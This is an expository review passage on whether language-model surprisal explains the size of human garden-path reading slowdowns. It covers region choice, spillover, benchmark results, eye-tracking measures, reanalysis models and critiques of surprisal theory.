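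The mean is the sum divided by the number of words, so it depends on where the region ends. Adding three words whose surprisal doesn't differ between conditions would leave the sum at 4 bits but halve the mean to 0.67. A mean is useful when the reading times are also averaged per word. Maina-Kilaas and Levy, for example, averaged both the observed and the predicted times over the critical word and the two words after it. If each bit added 3 milliseconds of reading time (an invented rate), the predicted slowdown would be 12 milliseconds in total, or 4 milliseconds per word. Comparing those 4 milliseconds with the total slowdown in people would understate the model's prediction by a factor of three.

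Spillover words need different treatment for people and for models. A reader may still be dealing with "turned" while looking at "noisy". A model's surprisal at "noisy" measures only how unexpected "noisy" is, and contains no leftover cost from "turned". Adding up surprisals over the spillover words therefore doesn't model spillover. The usual solution is to record people's reading times for each word separately and to predict each of them from the surprisal of that word and the two before it. If $d_t$ is the difference in surprisal between conditions at word $t$, the predicted difference in reading time is

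$$\Delta_t = b_0\, d_t + b_1\, d_{t-1} + b_2\, d_{t-2}$$

The researcher estimates the rates $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ from other sentences. Suppose they are 2, 2 and 1 milliseconds per bit and that the conditions don't differ before "turned". The predicted slowdown is then 12 milliseconds at "turned", 10 at "noisy" and 2 at "within". "Noisy" should take longer to read in the ambiguous version even though its own surprisal is lower there.

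How far the region has to extend depends on the task. In the maze task, most of the slowdown occurs on the critical word, because participants have to fit each word into the sentence before they can go on. In eye tracking, the region also depends on the measure. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the critical word and the next word separately, using only measures that end before the reader moves on to later words. This excludes total time.

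### The missing comma after "room"

The word-boundary correction, which counts the surprisal of the boundary after a word as part of that word's surprisal, can move part of a garden-path effect out of the disambiguating region. Oh and Schuler tested this on 24 of the NP/Z sentences from Huang and colleagues, using GPT-2 models of several sizes. They used ordinary sentences that the same participants had read to estimate how much the surprisal of the current word and of each of the two words before it slows reading. They then predicted the slowdown at each word of the region, with and without the correction.

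In their example, the models give a high probability to a comma after "room", which is reasonable because a clause such as "When the teacher left the room" normally ends with one. The uncorrected surprisal of "turned" includes the surprisal of a space appearing where a comma was likely. The correction moves that part to "room". In the control, the comma has already appeared after "left", so another is unlikely after "room" and the correction moves very little surprisal.

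Oh and Schuler found a different result at each word of the region:

- At the critical word, the predicted effect did not fall.
- At the first spillover word, it fell significantly for every model.
- At the second spillover word, it fell significantly for every model except GPT-2 Large.

The invented figures from the previous section show how the effect could stay the same at the one word whose surprisal had dropped. Suppose that a comma has a probability of 7/8 after "room" in the ambiguous version and close to zero in the control. In the ambiguous version, a space then has a probability of 1/8, or a surprisal of 3 bits, and the correction moves these 3 bits from "turned" to "room".

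| | room | turned | noisy | within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in surprisal, uncorrected (bits) | 0 | +6 | −1 | −1 |
| Predicted slowdown, uncorrected (ms) | 0 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Difference in surprisal, corrected (bits) | +3 | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Predicted slowdown, corrected (ms) | 6 | 12 | 7 | −1 |

At "turned", 3 bits of spillover from "room" offset the 3 bits lost from the word itself. Nothing offsets the losses at the next two words, so the region's total falls from 24 to 18 milliseconds. The missing 6 milliseconds are now at "room", just outside the region.

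Oh and Schuler conclude that surprisal underestimates human garden-path effects by more than earlier studies had reported. This is true of the region they defined, but in the example the prediction for the whole sentence hasn't changed, so part of the apparent loss comes from starting the region at "turned". It may be worth measuring "room" as well, because a participant in a self-paced experiment would see any comma attached to it, and the absence of one is already weak evidence against the object reading. That reading is still possible, since the clause could continue with "in a hurry", so "turned" remains the critical word.

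The size of the shift also depends on whether punctuation counts as the end of a word. If it does, the surprisal due to the missing comma stays on "turned". If it doesn't, "room" and "room," are different words, which is closer to what participants in self-paced reading see.

### Object relative clauses

In some constructions, different theories predict difficulty at different words, so the choice of region can determine which theory the results appear to support. The best-known English case is the object relative clause ("The director that the dancer admired"), which is harder to read than a subject relative clause ("The director that admired the dancer").

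Subject relatives are more common than object relatives in written English, so a reader should expect a verb after "that". "The" rules out a subject relative, so surprisal theory predicts the main slowdown at that word. Memory-based theories predict it at "admired", where the reader has to connect the verb to "the director" several words back.

Like the theories, the experiments differ on where the difficulty occurs. Maze studies found a slowdown at "the" and none at the verb, whereas eye-tracking and self-paced reading studies found one at the verb. Measuring only "the" in a maze experiment would therefore support surprisal theory, while measuring only the verb in an eye-tracking experiment would support memory-based theories. Summing reading times over the clause's three words would show that object relatives are harder without showing why.

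McCurdy and Hahn (2024), in *Lossy Context Surprisal Predicts Task-Dependent Patterns in Relative Clause Processing*, tried to explain both results with one model. Lossy-context surprisal is a word's surprisal given an imperfect memory of the preceding words:

$$-\log_2 p(w_t \mid M_{t-1})$$

Here $M_{t-1}$ is the context with some words missing. The model learns which words are most useful to keep, given a limit on the average share it can retain. It tends to lose distant words and common function words first. GPT-2 Medium supplies the predictions, so if no words are lost, the result is ordinary GPT-2 surprisal.

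When the model retained 60 per cent of the words, it predicted a slowdown at "the" and none at the verb, as in the maze data. At 20 per cent, it predicted a slowdown at the verb too, as in the eye-tracking data. McCurdy and Hahn suggest that the maze task makes people remember more of the sentence because they need it to choose the right word.

They chose these two rates by fitting reading times for other sentences, not the relative clauses. For the maze task, those sentences came from the same experiment. For eye tracking, no such data were available, so they took the rate from a different experiment. At both rates, the model also predicted a large slowdown at "the", but the eye-tracking study they modelled found only a small, non-significant one.

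That mismatch may come from the design. The two clauses contain the same words in a different order, so "the" follows "that" in the object relative and "admired" in the subject relative. Spillover from the verb could slow reading at "the" in the subject relative and hide the difference. Spillover could also explain the slowdown at the verb in object relatives, as one of the maze studies had proposed. McCurdy and Hahn checked this with data from another eye-tracking study, whose analysis had estimated spillover. The slowdown at the verb remained after they adjusted for spillover, so spillover is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the original analysis found that it contributed.

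A slowdown at the verb may come from completing a phrase rather than from the verb itself. *Processing at Phrase Boundaries During Self-Paced Reading* compared object relatives that end in a verb with ones that end in a verb and a preposition, like "The director that the dancer looked at". Readers slowed down most at the verb in the first kind and at the preposition in the second, which suggests that they slow down most at whichever word completes the phrase. In most experiments the verb is also the last word of the clause, so both explanations predict the same slowdown.

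Difficulty at the noun in the relative clause is no easier to interpret. Some researchers had attributed it to violated expectations. *Comprehension and Eye Movements in the Processing of Subject- and Object-Relative Clauses*, an eye-tracking study that included readers with dyslexia, found that the difference between the two kinds of clause was no longer significant, even at that noun, once the analysis controlled for working memory. Timkey and colleagues report results for "the", the noun and the verb separately, which is the safest course when theories disagree about where an effect should appear.

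### The ends of clauses and sentences

Readers spend extra time on the last word of a clause or sentence, which psycholinguists call a wrap-up effect. The cause is uncertain, but readers may be connecting the clause to earlier ones or returning to problems they had put off. Most reading studies leave these words out of their analyses.

One might expect the control sentence to solve the problem, since the same word ends the sentence in both conditions and any constant slowdown would cancel. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Wrap-Up Effects through an Information-Theoretic Lens*, give a reason to doubt this. They analysed English self-paced reading and eye-tracking data and tested whether the surprisals of all the words in a sentence so far could predict the time spent on its last word. Their measure was

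$$\text{INF}^{(k)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s(w_t)^k$$

With $k = 0$, the measure is the number of words, and with $k = 1$ it is their total surprisal. Larger values of $k$ give more weight to words with very high surprisal. The measure often improved predictions for the ends of clauses and sentences, but improved them little for words in the middle. Surprisal usually predicted better than length alone. Values of $k$ above 1 tended to do best, although the advantage was often within the margin of error.

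If wrap-up takes longer after a very surprising word, it will take longer in the garden-path sentence than in its control. Subtracting the control's reading time from the garden-path sentence's will then leave some wrap-up time in the difference.

Maina-Kilaas and Levy tested the same critical words in both positions by ending some sentences at "changed" and continuing others with "for a second time". In self-paced reading, the garden-path effect at "changed" was about 150 milliseconds when the word ended the sentence and about 70 when it didn't. Predictions from surprisal, length and frequency were also too low for the unambiguous controls, by an average of 232 milliseconds when "changed" came last and 17 when the sentence continued.

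They mainly wanted to test the digging-in effect, the claim that garden-path sentences get harder as the ambiguous part gets longer. Tabor and Hutchins had reported it in 2004, using only sentences that ended at the critical word. In the new experiments, longer sentences tended to increase the garden-path effect when the critical word was last and to reduce it when it wasn't. Neither trend was significant in self-paced reading, and the evidence that position changed the pattern fell just short of significance, so the question is still open. The results also cast doubt on a difference that Futrell and colleagues noted between people and some models, which showed the opposite pattern. Their "the book grew" sentences were based on those from 2004, and people may have shown their pattern only because "grew" ended the sentence.

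A clause boundary just before the region can also affect reading times there. In the control, readers may slow down at "left," because it ends a clause, and only two words separate it from "turned". If the slowdown carries over to "turned", it will lengthen reading times in the control and make the garden-path effect look smaller. A longer subject, such as "the room next to the library", would put more words between the two, but it would also give readers more time with the wrong interpretation. The subject has to be the same in both conditions.

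### Signs of a badly placed region

A difference between conditions before the critical word always needs an explanation. A left-to-right model's surprisal at "room" can't depend on "turned", and a participant in a self-paced experiment hasn't seen "turned" yet, so the difference must come from something earlier. In a comma design, some difference is normal because "room" is more predictable after "left the" than after "left, the". Readers may therefore read "room" faster in the ambiguous version, and spillover from this can hide part of the slowdown at "turned". If they read "room" more slowly, they may already be giving up the object reading because of an unintended cue such as plausibility. In eye tracking, a small early effect can also arise because readers see part of the next word in advance. Plotting every word from the comma to the end of the sentence makes these patterns easy to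 spot.

The region can also end in the wrong place. If the slowdown is still growing at the last word of the region, the region ends too early. If most of the effect comes from a word that ends the sentence, wrap-up may be responsible. A result can't support a general claim if it changes direction when the researcher moves the region by one word or switches from the critical word to the sum over the region.

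An unambiguous version of the sentence provides another check. "When the teacher coughed the room turned noisy" also lacks a comma, but "the room" cannot be the object of "coughed". If adding a comma lowers the surprisal of "turned" as much here as in the version with "left", the drop in that region reflects the comma rather than the ambiguity.

A predicted slowdown can also grow when surprisals inside the region stay the same. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, trained GPT-2 models further on garden-path sentences to make their surprisals better match human reading times. In early tests, the models got closer to the human slowdown by lowering the surprisal of words outside the region. The regression uses those outside words to estimate its rate in milliseconds per bit, so halving their surprisals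 doubles the rate. The predicted slowdown then doubles too, even though the surprisal difference inside the region is unchanged. Yoshida and colleagues prevented this by penalising changes in the rate. Researchers comparing any two models can detect the problem by reporting the difference in bits and the rate separately.

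## Testing whether surprisal predicts the size of the slowdown

Language models usually give the critical word of a garden-path sentence a higher surprisal than the same word in the control, so surprisal theory predicts difficulty where readers have it. The theory also predicts the size of the slowdown. If effort is proportional to surprisal, each bit should add the same number of milliseconds in a garden-path sentence as in any other, and the difference in surprisal should account for the whole garden-path effect.

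### The conversion test

In *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) turned this claim into a test that most later studies follow. Participants in a garden-path experiment also read filler sentences, which contain none of the ambiguities under study. A regression on the fillers estimates how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, after allowing for word length, frequency and position. The researcher multiplies this rate by the difference in surprisal between the garden-path sentence and its control to predict the slowdown, then compares the prediction with the slowdown measured in readers.

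*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* works through a simplified case with published figures. In sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", GPT-2's surprisal for the disambiguating region is about 4 bits higher on average than in control sentences that include "who was". Reading times on the filler sentences rise by roughly 2 milliseconds per bit. The predicted slowdown is 4 × 2 = 8 milliseconds, but readers took over 300 milliseconds longer, nearly 40 times as much.

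The rate of 2 milliseconds per bit is rounded, but a more exact rate would still predict a slowdown far below 300 milliseconds. In the regression behind the rate, each bit adds 1.12 milliseconds on the word itself, 1.12 on the next word and 0.58 on the one after that. If all 4 bits fell on the critical word, the predicted slowdown for the region would be 11 milliseconds. Predicting 300 milliseconds at 2 milliseconds per bit would require a surprisal difference of 150 bits, which would make the region more than $10^{45}$ times less probable in the garden-path sentence.

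van Schijndel and Linzen ran the test on three constructions, using surprisals from LSTM models and existing self-paced reading data. One was the NP/Z ambiguity ("When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm"). Another was the NP/S ambiguity ("The girl found the lamb remained calm"), in which the verb takes either a noun phrase or a whole sentence as its complement. In the third, the reduced relative, a verb such as "fed" looks like the main verb but belongs to a shortened relative clause. The average slowdowns were 15 milliseconds for NP/S and 28 for NP/Z, from 224 participants, and 22 for reduced relatives, from another 73.

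Surprisal predicted a slowdown in all three constructions but underestimated its size, slightly for NP/S and greatly for NP/Z. It also predicted more difficulty for NP/S than for NP/Z, whereas readers had more difficulty with NP/Z. The wrong order is harder to fix than the underestimates, because assuming a larger slowdown per bit of surprisal would multiply every prediction by the same factor, which could close a gap in size but would leave the order unchanged.

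The human data on this point were weak, though. There were too few participants to establish the differences between constructions statistically, and a different group of people read the reduced relatives. The slowdowns were also small compared with earlier laboratory work, which found 70 milliseconds for NP/Z.

### A benchmark with 2,000 readers

Huang and colleagues designed their dataset to remove these doubts. Each of their 2,000 participants read 40 fillers and 52 experimental sentences, with only four sentences from any one condition to limit how much they got used to a construction. Between 220 and 440 people read each item. The researchers computed surprisal with GPT-2 Small and with an LSTM trained on about 80 million words of Wikipedia.

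The table gives the slowdown on the word after the critical word, where most of the effects were largest. The ranges are 95 per cent credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95 per cent probability under the statistical model.

| Construction | Example, up to the critical word | Slowdown in readers |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative | The girl fed the lamb remained | 202 ms (179 to 224) |
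| NP/Z | When the girl attacked the lamb remained | 150 ms (117 to 184) |
| NP/S | The girl found the lamb remained | 64 ms (34 to 92) |
| Agreement error | Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops | 57 ms (45 to 70) |
| High attachment | Janet charmed the executive of the assistants who decides | 27 ms (16 to 36) |

In the last example, the singular verb "decides" forces the relative clause to describe "the executive", the higher of the two nouns in the structure. In the control, both nouns are singular, so the clause could describe either. Two other comparisons, low attachment (where the clause has to describe the nearer noun) and object relative clauses, showed no reliable slowdown at this word.

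Surprisal again predicted the direction of the effect correctly in most cases. For reduced relatives, however, GPT-2 predicted a slowdown of 7 milliseconds, while readers slowed by 202. The human effect was about 10 times the prediction for NP/S, 7 times for agreement errors and 5 times for high attachment. The predictions for the three garden-path constructions were also too close together to tell apart, although readers found reduced relatives much harder than NP/Z, and NP/Z much harder than NP/S. Since the same people had now read all three constructions, with the same critical words, small samples could no longer explain the misordering.

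The dataset is also large enough to compare individual sentences. The slowdown for NP/Z sentences ranged from 59 to 258 milliseconds. For all three garden-path constructions, estimates from two random halves of the participants agreed well (reliabilities above 0.8), so the differences between sentences were stable. Surprisal accounted for at most about half of the explainable differences between sentences, and usually less.

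The slowdown from agreement errors is hard to explain by probability alone. The verb in "the doctors stops" should be extremely improbable, because no analysis makes the phrase grammatical. Yet it slowed readers by less than a third as much as a reduced relative, which is grammatical. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may have attributed the error to a typo or a memory lapse and moved on.

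They favour reanalysis, an older explanation for the large effects. On this view, readers keep only one or a few analyses of a sentence in mind. When the critical word fits none of them, readers must rebuild the right one from memory, which takes extra time. Reanalysis also fits the attachment results, if readers attach a relative clause to the nearest noun by default. Surprisal theory predicts that both high and low attachment will be read more slowly than ambiguous attachment, because a verb that fits either noun gains probability from both analyses. Some earlier experiments found both slowdowns, and the difference in results may depend on how deeply the task makes people read.

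Readers evidently spent a long time on garden-path sentences but often kept the wrong interpretation. After "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", participants had to say whether the girl fed the lamb. Only 44 per cent answered questions of this kind correctly, and 37 per cent did so for NP/Z sentences.

### Giving syntax more weight

A language model learns to predict exact words, but a reader trying to understand a sentence may care more about its structure. If so, a word that signals an unexpected structure should slow the reader more than its ordinary surprisal predicts. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) tested this in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* by measuring the surprisal due to structure separately.

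They used supertags, labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. "Gathered" has one supertag in "The squirrels gathered near the tree", where it has no object, and another in "The squirrels gathered a few acorns". Their LSTM models estimated the probability of each supertag $c$ for word $n$ twice, once before seeing the word and once after. Syntactic surprisal combines the two estimates:

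$$s_{\text{syn}}(w_n) = -\log_2 \sum_{c} p(c \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)\; p(c \mid w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})$$

The word "microbes" is rare, but a noun is likely after "the newfound", so its ordinary surprisal there is high and its syntactic surprisal is low. When Arehalli and colleagues used the benchmark's filler sentences to estimate a separate slowdown per unit of each measure, the predicted garden-path effects grew, but they were still only about a tenth of the human effects.

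This result counts against one way of reweighting predictions, and the measure also has flaws. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, point out that it can be above zero when the probabilities haven't changed. If two supertags each have a probability of 1/2 both before and after the word, the formula gives 1 bit, although the reader has learned nothing about the word's structure. The measure also covers only one word at a time. In a reduced relative, "remained" should make the reader revise the analysis of "fed", several words back, but a supertag for "remained" can't express that revision.

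### Moving on or going back

In self-paced reading, a single button-press time combines everything the reader does at a word. Participants can't look back, so any rethinking has to happen before they press the button. Timkey and colleagues separated these processes by recording the eye movements of 368 people who read the benchmark's sentences. They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from models that included transformers, LSTMs, models that build explicit sentence structures and models with deliberately imperfect memory.

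They sorted trials by where the eyes went after the first reading of a word and took four measures:

- forward reading time: the time spent on the word before the eyes move on to the right;
- regressions out: how often the eyes go back to the left instead;
- regressive gaze duration: the time spent on the word before the eyes go back;
- regressive go-past time: in those same trials, the time on the word plus all rereading until the eyes move past it.

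The table compares the human effects with the closest prediction from any model, averaged over the three garden-path constructions. For regressions, the figures show how much more often readers went back in the ambiguous sentences than in the controls.

| Measure | Critical word: readers | Critical word: closest model | Next word: readers | Next word: closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
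| Regressions out | +92% | +8% | +102% | +21% |
| Regressive go-past time | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicts close to the full human effect when people read forward, but far too small an effect when they go back to earlier words. For regressive gaze duration, it predicted at most 6 milliseconds of a 51-millisecond slowdown. One exception in forward reading was the word after the critical word in reduced relatives, where readers slowed by 33 milliseconds and GPT-2 predicted 11. Similarly, at "the" in object relative clauses, forward reading time rose by 17 milliseconds, close to the predicted 14, but regressions rose by 109 per cent, compared with a prediction of at most 36 per cent.

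A higher conversion rate would not make the predicted slowdowns for rereading large enough. At 12.4 milliseconds per bit, the top of the range for any model's go-past rate, a model would need a surprisal difference of about 34 bits to predict even the low end of the human effect at the next word. The model with that rate gave no word in the experiment a surprisal above 25 bits.

A curved linking function wouldn't help either. Timkey and colleagues matched critical words with filler words of similar surprisal. After words of 12 to 15 bits, regressive go-past time averaged 802 milliseconds in the fillers and 1,840 in the ambiguous garden-path sentences. Any function of surprisal alone predicts the same reading time for both groups, so no curve can fit both. This argument assumes that GPT-2's surprisals are right for both groups. If the critical words were far less probable for readers than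 GPT-2's surprisals imply, the two groups wouldn't really be matched.

Timkey and colleagues use forward reading time to answer this objection. If the models' probabilities were badly wrong for garden-path sentences, surprisal should fail to predict this measure too. This is a good argument, but the forward results leave some room for doubt. The human effect at the critical word could be anything from 6 to 27 milliseconds, so many predictions would match it. The measure also excludes every trial in which the reader went back, and in many of the remaining trials the reader may never have adopted the wrong interpretation. Surprisal might then match the average for a favourable selection of trials.

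The outcome therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure. Forward reading time is better suited to testing whether a model's predictions resemble a reader's, because it is less affected by recovery from errors. A claim about the total difficulty of a sentence has to include regressions and rereading. Ordinary gaze duration combines the time before forward and backward eye movements, and go-past time adds rereading on only some trials, so an average of either can hide the difference between trials where the reader moves on and trials where the reader goes back. Self-paced reading can show that surprisal underpredicts the slowdown, but not which part of the process it misses.

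### Limiting the number of interpretations

Perhaps the theory is right and the models retain more information than readers do. A language model may keep the correct analysis of a garden-path sentence available throughout, whereas a reader with limited memory has dropped it. The critical word would then be much less probable for the reader than for the model.

*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* tests this with recurrent neural network grammars, which predict words and sentence structure together. The models assign each possible structure, or parse, its own probability, and the probability of the next word is an average over parses:

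$$p(w_{t} \mid w_1 \ldots w_{t-1}) = \sum_{s} p(w_{t} \mid s,\, w_1 \ldots w_{t-1})\; p(s \mid w_1 \ldots w_{t-1})$$

The researcher can limit the number of parses, $s$, that the model keeps. The study used 20 trained models and 12 limits, from one parse to 1,000. Garden-path effects were largest with roughly two to ten parses, as the hypothesis predicts. With a limit of one, the parses were so poor that the critical word was about equally surprising in both versions of the sentence. At every limit, the predicted slowdowns were far smaller than the human ones.

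The study then forced the models into the wrong interpretation by discarding every parse consistent with the correct one, but the predicted slowdown was still too small. In an invented example, the wrong interpretation has a probability of 0.98 and gives "remained" a probability of 0.0005, while the correct one has a probability of 0.02 and gives it 0.05. The weighted average probability of "remained" is about 0.0015, or 9.4 bits of surprisal. Discarding the correct interpretation lowers it to 0.0005, or 11 bits, which adds only 1.6 bits, or about 3 milliseconds at the usual rate.

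The figure of 0.0005 is still a problem. "Remained" is ungrammatical under the wrong interpretation, and a reader fully committed to that interpretation might consider it practically impossible, but neural models rarely give any word a probability that close to zero. The experiment therefore rules out a limit on the number of parses as the explanation for these models' shortfall, but it leaves open how improbable the word is for a reader who holds only the wrong parse. If human memory has a fixed limit, imposing that limit on the models should also improve the fit to both kinds of sentence, yet models with more parses predicted reading times better on the ordinary sentences.

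### Training a model to show the effect

Yoshida and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on the benchmark's garden-path sentences to find out whether any neural model's surprisal could predict the full slowdown. They tested it on held-out sentences whose ambiguous verbs and critical regions shared no words with the training sentences, and took the conversion rate from the fillers as usual.

Before this training, GPT-2 Small predicted 7 per cent of the human slowdown for reduced relatives, 19 per cent for NP/S and 15 per cent for NP/Z, measured on the word after the critical word. After training, these figures rose to 73, 83 and 73 per cent, and the predicted slowdowns for the three constructions were in the right order. The model also predicted reading times better in three collections of ordinary text. It became worse at predicting the text itself, and its perplexity on Natural Stories rose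 from 53 to 80, but its accuracy on BLiMP fell only from 82 to 80 per cent.

The model had learned something more general than a list of difficult verbs. When Yoshida and colleagues trained it on reduced relatives alone, with no NP/S or NP/Z sentences, its predicted slowdown rose from 10 to 52 milliseconds for NP/S and from 18 to 49 for NP/Z. The NP/S prediction is close to the human slowdown, but the NP/Z prediction is less than half the human slowdown for those sentences.

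Researchers had tested many models, found that all of them fell short, and concluded that surprisal could not explain the effect. Yoshida and colleagues produced a model that comes close, which is strong evidence against that common inference. However, they did this by giving the model the kind of data it was meant to explain, so its success does not show that readers' expectations resemble the model's probabilities. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, predicting slowdowns this large requires surprisal differences of dozens of bits, and nothing in readers' ordinary experience of language would obviously produce them.

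To check that their method couldn't reproduce just any slowdown, Yoshida and colleagues trained models on object relative clauses, where many researchers attribute the difficulty at the verb to memory. The best model captured only 22 per cent of the effect, and the training usually made predictions for ordinary text worse. This result is reassuring, but the comparison wasn't like-for-like, because they left spillover out of the regression in this experiment. A surprising noun just before the verb therefore could not contribute to the predicted slowdown at the verb.

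### Measuring the change in structure

Zhou and colleagues keep Levy's idea that effort reflects a change of belief, but their measure, syntactic belief update, covers only the change in beliefs about structure, not the words themselves.

Their parser assigns probabilities to all possible tree structures for the sentence, with mask symbols in place of the words still to come. This resembles the benchmark's self-paced reading task, in which dashes showed participants how many words remained. If $q$ is the distribution over trees $y$ before the new word and $p$ the distribution after it, the size of the update is a Rényi divergence:

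$$D_\alpha(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log_2 \sum_{y} p(y) \left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how strongly the measure emphasises the most probable structures. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula becomes the relative entropy that Levy used. Suppose two structures have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new word reverses them. The update is 2.5 bits when $\alpha$ is close to 1 and 3.0 bits when $\alpha$ is 2.

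Syntactic belief update correctly ranked the three garden-path constructions by how much they slow human readers, but ordinary surprisal and syntactic surprisal did not in the same comparison. The ranking stayed correct when Zhou and colleagues estimated the conversion rate from ordinary sentences alone. Predictions were closer to the human slowdowns at higher values of $\alpha$, which suggests that readers are most sensitive to changes in the leading interpretations.

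However, the predicted slowdowns were still too small, even when the regression used the garden-path sentences. The measure also didn't explain why some sentences are harder than others of the same type, and syntactic surprisal generally did better at this. Its main success is therefore putting three constructions in the right order, when only six orders are possible. Zhou and colleagues also report that another way of drawing the trees, and some other formulas, often failed to match the human pattern. A correct order is weaker evidence after a search among alternatives, so the measure needs to be tested on constructions that weren't used to choose it.

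### A large cost on some trials

All the predictions so far concern averages. An average slowdown of 200 milliseconds could mean that every reader slows by about that much, or that half slow by 400 milliseconds and the rest hardly at all. Paape, Linzen and Vasishth (2026) built a statistical model of the second possibility in *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms*.

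In Paape and colleagues' model, a participant on a given trial may or may not be paying attention, and may or may not adopt the wrong interpretation. A participant who does adopt it then either rereads or silently reanalyses the sentence, at the critical word or just after it, and this attempt can succeed or fail. Each step has a probability, and some steps add time, measured in milliseconds. Paape and colleagues estimated these probabilities and times together from reading times, rereading, and participants' answers or judgements in six experiments, which covered self-paced reading with and without rereading, eye tracking and the maze task.

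They estimate that readers adopt the wrong interpretation in about a fifth of trials with unambiguous sentences, and that ambiguity raises this share by 42 to 55 percentage points. Adopting the wrong interpretation adds only 11 to 18 milliseconds at the critical word, while silent reanalysis adds 441 to 494. If ambiguity makes half of all trials 450 milliseconds longer, the average slowdown is 225 milliseconds, which is much closer to the benchmark's results than the slowdowns predicted from ordinary models' surprisal.

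The mixture model also predicted held-out data far better than a regression on GPT-2 surprisal. It improved the expected log-likelihood by 9,114 over a baseline with only the length of the region, compared with 2,191 for the surprisal regression. Adding surprisal to the mixture model raised the gain to 9,453, so predictability still added some information.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks from these numbers. The mixture model has a separate garden-path probability for ambiguous sentences, estimated from the data, whereas surprisal has to predict from the words alone which sentences will be hard. The surprisal regression also assumes a single distribution of reading times around its prediction, so it could not have produced a mixture of fast and very slow trials even with perfect surprisals. In a fairer rival model, surprisal would determine the probability that a reader needs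 to reanalyse. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen similarly suggest in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* that a spike in surprisal could trigger reanalysis.

Most of this evidence also comes from the same benchmark. Zhou and colleagues, Yoshida and colleagues, Arehalli and colleagues and the study of parse limits all used its garden-path reading times. The eye-tracking study used its sentences, and the benchmark's participants make up about four fifths of those in the mixture model's data. The dispute therefore rests largely on 24 sets of English sentences, so agreement between these studies is not independent confirmation.

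### What could count against surprisal theory

When the conversion test fails, the fault could lie with the theory or with the language model that stands in for the reader. Two papers from 2026 argue that current practice gives no way to decide. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, proves that some language model will fit any pattern of difficulty whatever. Let $d(w \mid c)$ be the effort that word $w$ takes in context $c$. Then define a model by

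$$q(w \mid c) = \frac{2^{-d(w \mid c)}}{\sum_{w'} 2^{-d(w' \mid c)}}$$

Suppose only three words can come next, and they take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort. Halving once for each unit of effort gives numerators of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These add up to 7/8, so the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The surprisals are 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits, each 0.19 below the effort, so effort rises by one unit per bit, as the theory predicts. This would be true even if effort depended on the words' alphabetical order, because the probabilities are calculated from the effort.

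The construction needs a baseline that can change between contexts, such as the 0.19 in the example. Cotterell notes that the construction would otherwise have a gap, because the probabilities would have to add up to one on their own. The conversion test doesn't allow a free baseline for each sentence, so it is stricter than the version of the theory in the proof. The extra strictness barely matters for an improbable word, because lowering the probability of "remained" from 1 per cent to almost zero can raise its surprisal by any amount, while the other words' surprisals fall by only about 0.015 bits if they share the freed probability in proportion.

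Cotterell complains that researchers no longer say which language model should be used, while acknowledging that nobody claims just any model will do. Hale tied surprisal to a grammar that readers were assumed to use. Later work mostly assumed that the right model was the one that best matched its training text. This assumption is testable because it implies that models that predict text better should also predict reading times better. The poor fit of large models to reading times for ordinary English contradicts it. Cotterell allows that training on a different kind of text, such as conversation, might still give the right probabilities.

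The other critique, *Surprisal is Not a Theory* by Buxó-Lugo and colleagues, concerns the use of models as measuring instruments. Surprisal theory describes what readers compute, but using a model to test it also requires assumptions about how they compute it. According to Cotterell, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object mainly to models whose workings are opaque. Cotterell replies that they give no criterion for deciding which models are opaque, and that the objection would apply to any measurement of a theory of this kind.

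Both critiques leave surprisal theory testable if researchers choose the language model on grounds other than reading times. Cotterell would derive the model from independent facts about the reader, such as working memory capacity. Yoshida and colleagues suggest restricting the model's training, for instance to the amount of text a person could encounter. They also suggest committing to the stronger claim that readers actually hold the competing structures in mind, with the probabilities the theory assigns. Evidence from the brain could then count against the theory. Reanalysis would also become a true rival, because readers don't need to rebuild a structure they already have in mind.

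By this standard, the failed predictions are more informative than the successful ones. The models with few parses, and the models with imperfect memory in the eye-tracking study, were based on specific claims about readers that did not depend on garden-path reading times. When their predictions fell short, those versions of surprisal theory lost support. The successful predictions came from the fine-tuned GPT-2, which was not based on any such claim in advance.

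The eye-tracking data could still provide a demanding test of a fine-tuned model, because the model was not trained on them. Forward reading slows by 17 milliseconds at the critical word, and ordinary GPT-2 already predicts 12 of those. A fine-tuned model whose surprisal difference was ten times as large would predict about 120 milliseconds at the same number of milliseconds per unit of surprisal, far more than the observed slowdown. That result would count against the model as an account of readers' expectations. If its forward predictions stayed near 17 milliseconds while its predictions for rereading rose to the human level, the case for treating reanalysis as a separate process would be much weaker.

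## Choosing a unit when words differ between languages

The Turkish word "evlerimizde" means "in our houses". Turkish adds the plural, the possessor and the location to "ev" ("house") as endings (ev-ler-imiz-de), so it uses one word where English uses three. Suppose each version has a total surprisal of 12 bits in context. The average is 12 bits per word in Turkish and 4 in English. Both versions have 11 letters, so the average per letter is the same, about 1.09 bits.

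Reading times have the same problem. If each bit of surprisal added 2 milliseconds of reading time (an invented rate), either version would take 24 milliseconds longer to read, but the average increase would be 24 milliseconds per word in Turkish and 8 in English. A researcher could easily mistake this for a difference between Turkish and English readers.

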